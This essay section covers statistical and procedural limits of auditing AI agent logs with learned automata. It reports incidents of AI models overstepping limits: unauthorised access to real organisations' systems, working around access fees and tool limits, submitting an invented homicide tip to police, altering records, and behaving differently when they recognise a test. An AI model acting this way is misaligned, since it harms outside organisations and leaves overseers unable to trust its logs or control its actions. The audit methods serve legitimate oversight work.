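The actions that most concern an auditor can be this rare. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and servers in ways nobody intended. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a token or a fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get around its web tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not publish the number of incidents or of transcripts it had reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't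 calculate how often this happened.

Anthropic did publish such figures for more serious incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. At that rate, a log of 500 runs would have a 2% chance of containing an example, and an operator would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance.

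The rate depends heavily on the situation, which the average does not show. Four of the six runs came from a single exercise, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company. In another set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and disabled the safeguards that block cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 11% to 35%, because there were so few runs, but even its lower end is thousands of times the rate in Anthropic's review. A "never" claim that holds for one log may therefore fail when the agent faces different tasks.

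An auditor who draws conclusions from many missing transitions at once also needs more runs. SWE-agent's automaton, for example, leaves out more than 500 possible pairs of neighbouring events. To be 95% confident that every pair missing from the log occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, the auditor needs about 930 runs, compared with 300 for a single pair.

### "This rule is always kept"

For a rule that applies only in certain situations, the number of runs matters less than the number of times the situation arises. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 runs from the support agent, and the agent handed over whenever a run reached a second error. If tools fail 20% of the time, about 250 of these runs reach a second error, and the auditor can be 95% confident that the agent breaks the rule on fewer than 1.2% of such occasions. If tools fail 2% of the time, only about eight runs reach a second error, and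 the upper limit at the same confidence rises to 31%. The auditor would then need about 36,000 runs to lower the limit to 1%.

Formal verification of a learned automaton can mislead an auditor even when the proof is correct, because the proof concerns the automaton rather than the agent. The proof comes from a model checker, a program that examines all the paths through a state machine to determine whether a stated property holds. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest probabilistic model checking as one use for their learned chains.

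A model checker run on a learned automaton can wrongly rule out behavior or wrongly report it as possible, as the support agent's four runs show. It can prove from the unmerged tree that the agent never makes two successful calls in one case, which is false. The directly-follows automaton loses the handover rule, so the checker wrongly reports that the agent may hand over after one error.

Suppose $A$ is the set of traces the agent can produce and $M$ is the set the learned machine accepts. An auditor who proves that every trace in $M$ obeys a rule can apply that proof to the agent only if $A$ is contained in $M$. A perfect replay score on the log shows only that $M$ contains the recorded runs.

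Held-out runs can partly close this gap. If the machine accepts all of 400 new runs, the auditor can be 95% confident that it will reject fewer than 0.75% of future runs under the same conditions. If a model checker has proved a rule for the machine, the agent should then break that rule in fewer than 0.75% of runs. But the auditor could get the same limit by checking the rule directly on the 400 raw traces.

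The machine is more useful earlier, when the auditor doesn't yet know which rules to check. A transition that looks wrong, or a state that always leads to a handover, can suggest a rule. The auditor should then test that rule on runs the learner hasn't used, because anyone who searches a large diagram for patterns will find some that are due to chance.

An operator can also make a proof about the learned machine apply to the agent by having the harness block every event for which the machine has no transition. The agent can then follow only paths in the machine, so any rule proved about the order of symbols holds for the agent, provided the harness labels each event correctly before it happens. However, the harness would also block legitimate behaviour that the log did not contain.

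### "Behaviour has changed since the last version"

Learning an automaton from each version's log and comparing the diagrams is an unreliable way to detect a change in the agent's behavior, because rare transitions can appear in one log and not the other by chance. Suppose a transition occurs in 1 of every 500 runs, and the operator has 500 runs from each version. Even if the behavior hasn't changed, there is a 46% chance that the transition appears in only one of the logs. If there are several such transitions, the diagrams are very likely to differ.

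Models also differ in real ways. Cho and colleagues built separate automata for four language models on the same customer-service tasks and found that the automata shared a core of 80% to 92% of their transitions. Some of the remaining differences may come from the models' typical behavior and others from this kind of sampling.

Comparing counts is safer than comparing diagrams, but detecting small changes still requires large logs. If an action rises from 1% to 2% of runs, an auditor needs about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If it rises from 1 in 10,000 runs to 2 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 235,000 runs of each.

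The tasks must also stay the same, because a new version may serve different customers or use different tools. Each log entry should therefore record the versions of the model, instructions and harness. Without these, an auditor can't tell whether the agent or the workload changed.

An auditor needs far fewer runs when testing both versions in a situation that provokes the behaviour. In its follow-up to the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic recreated one of the exercises as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. About a dozen runs per model would usually be enough to detect a difference that large.

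### Missing and altered records

Everything so far assumes the log is complete. Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity runs used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set that also had internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found no further incidents of similar severity.

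Even a few missing runs can make an auditor badly underestimate how often an action occurs. Finding no example of the action in 30,000 logged runs seems to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. But if the log omits 1% of all runs, and every missing run contains the action, the true rate is about 100 times that limit. The auditor should therefore compare the number of logged runs with an independent count, such as the one in the model provider's bills. A payment system's refund records can show whether individual events are missing from the log.

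An agent may also change the records. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include an agent that altered records and one that mislabelled a transcript. If an agent can edit its log, a learner may accurately model a false history. The operator should have a separate program write the log to storage that the agent can't modify. Each entry can include a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry, which makes later changes detectable. These measures protect recorded entries but can't reveal an event that the program never recorded.

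European law sets only general requirements for such logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system after it goes into use. The article does not list tool calls, instructions or model versions. It specifies minimum contents, such as the time of each use and the input that produced a match, only for certain biometric identification systems. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months.

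The logging duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary customer-support agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its auditor may have to rely on whatever the operator chose to record.

### Harmful content in an ordinary event

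Even with a complete log, an auditor can miss harmful conduct if the abstraction function discards the content. In one of the October cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a tip about a homicide and submitted it through a police form. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. If the alphabet consisted of tool names, this event would have the same symbol as any other form submission.

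The link-shortening cases pose the same problem, because each request could look like an ordinary use of the web tool. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has a related weakness, since an adversary can produce traces that replay perfectly by using only the usual pairs of neighbouring events.

Rijo reports that Anthropic found most of the October cases by reviewing transcripts. A learned automaton can help an auditor choose which transcripts to read first, but only if the order of events is unusual. The auditor also needs to read a random sample of ordinary-looking runs and search the raw text for things the symbols omit, such as outside web addresses or large payments.

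### Testing the agent at a chosen point

An auditor who can run the agent can create rare situations instead of waiting for them to occur. To test the support agent's error rule, the auditor can take 300 logged conversations that contain one error, restart the agent from each, and make its next tool call fail. If the agent hands over every time, the auditor can be 95% confident that it breaks the rule in fewer than 1% of such conversations. Getting the same 1% limit from ordinary logs takes about 36,000 runs when tools fail 2% of the time. The conversations should come from many different cases, because repeating one conversation 300 times would show only how the agent behaves in that conversation.

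Anthropic used this approach to investigate its cybersecurity incidents. It restarted models from points in the recorded runs and edited the evidence they saw. When Claude Opus 4.7 was given clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued even when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

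These experiments also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, it had attributed the attacks to Claude's belief that the real systems were part of the exercise, because Claude had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. After further analysis, Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased towards this belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written. An auditor should be equally cautious about reasoning in a log.

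Tests can also mislead an auditor, because an agent may recognise them and behave differently. In a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it withheld the full results of a set of extreme scenarios because the model had often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour in those scenarios to represent what it would do in real situations. An automaton learned from those runs might not represent it either, however well it fitted them.

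The simulated cybersecurity exercise raises a similar doubt. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems. An auditor can make tests harder to recognize by starting them from real conversations and making the simulated errors match real ones, but can't be sure that the agent hasn't noticed it is being tested.

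Even so, repeated tests can correct a false impression from a single run. In one of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real. From the log alone, an auditor might have concluded that this model stops when it recognises a real system. But when Anthropic restarted the model from points in that run, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs.
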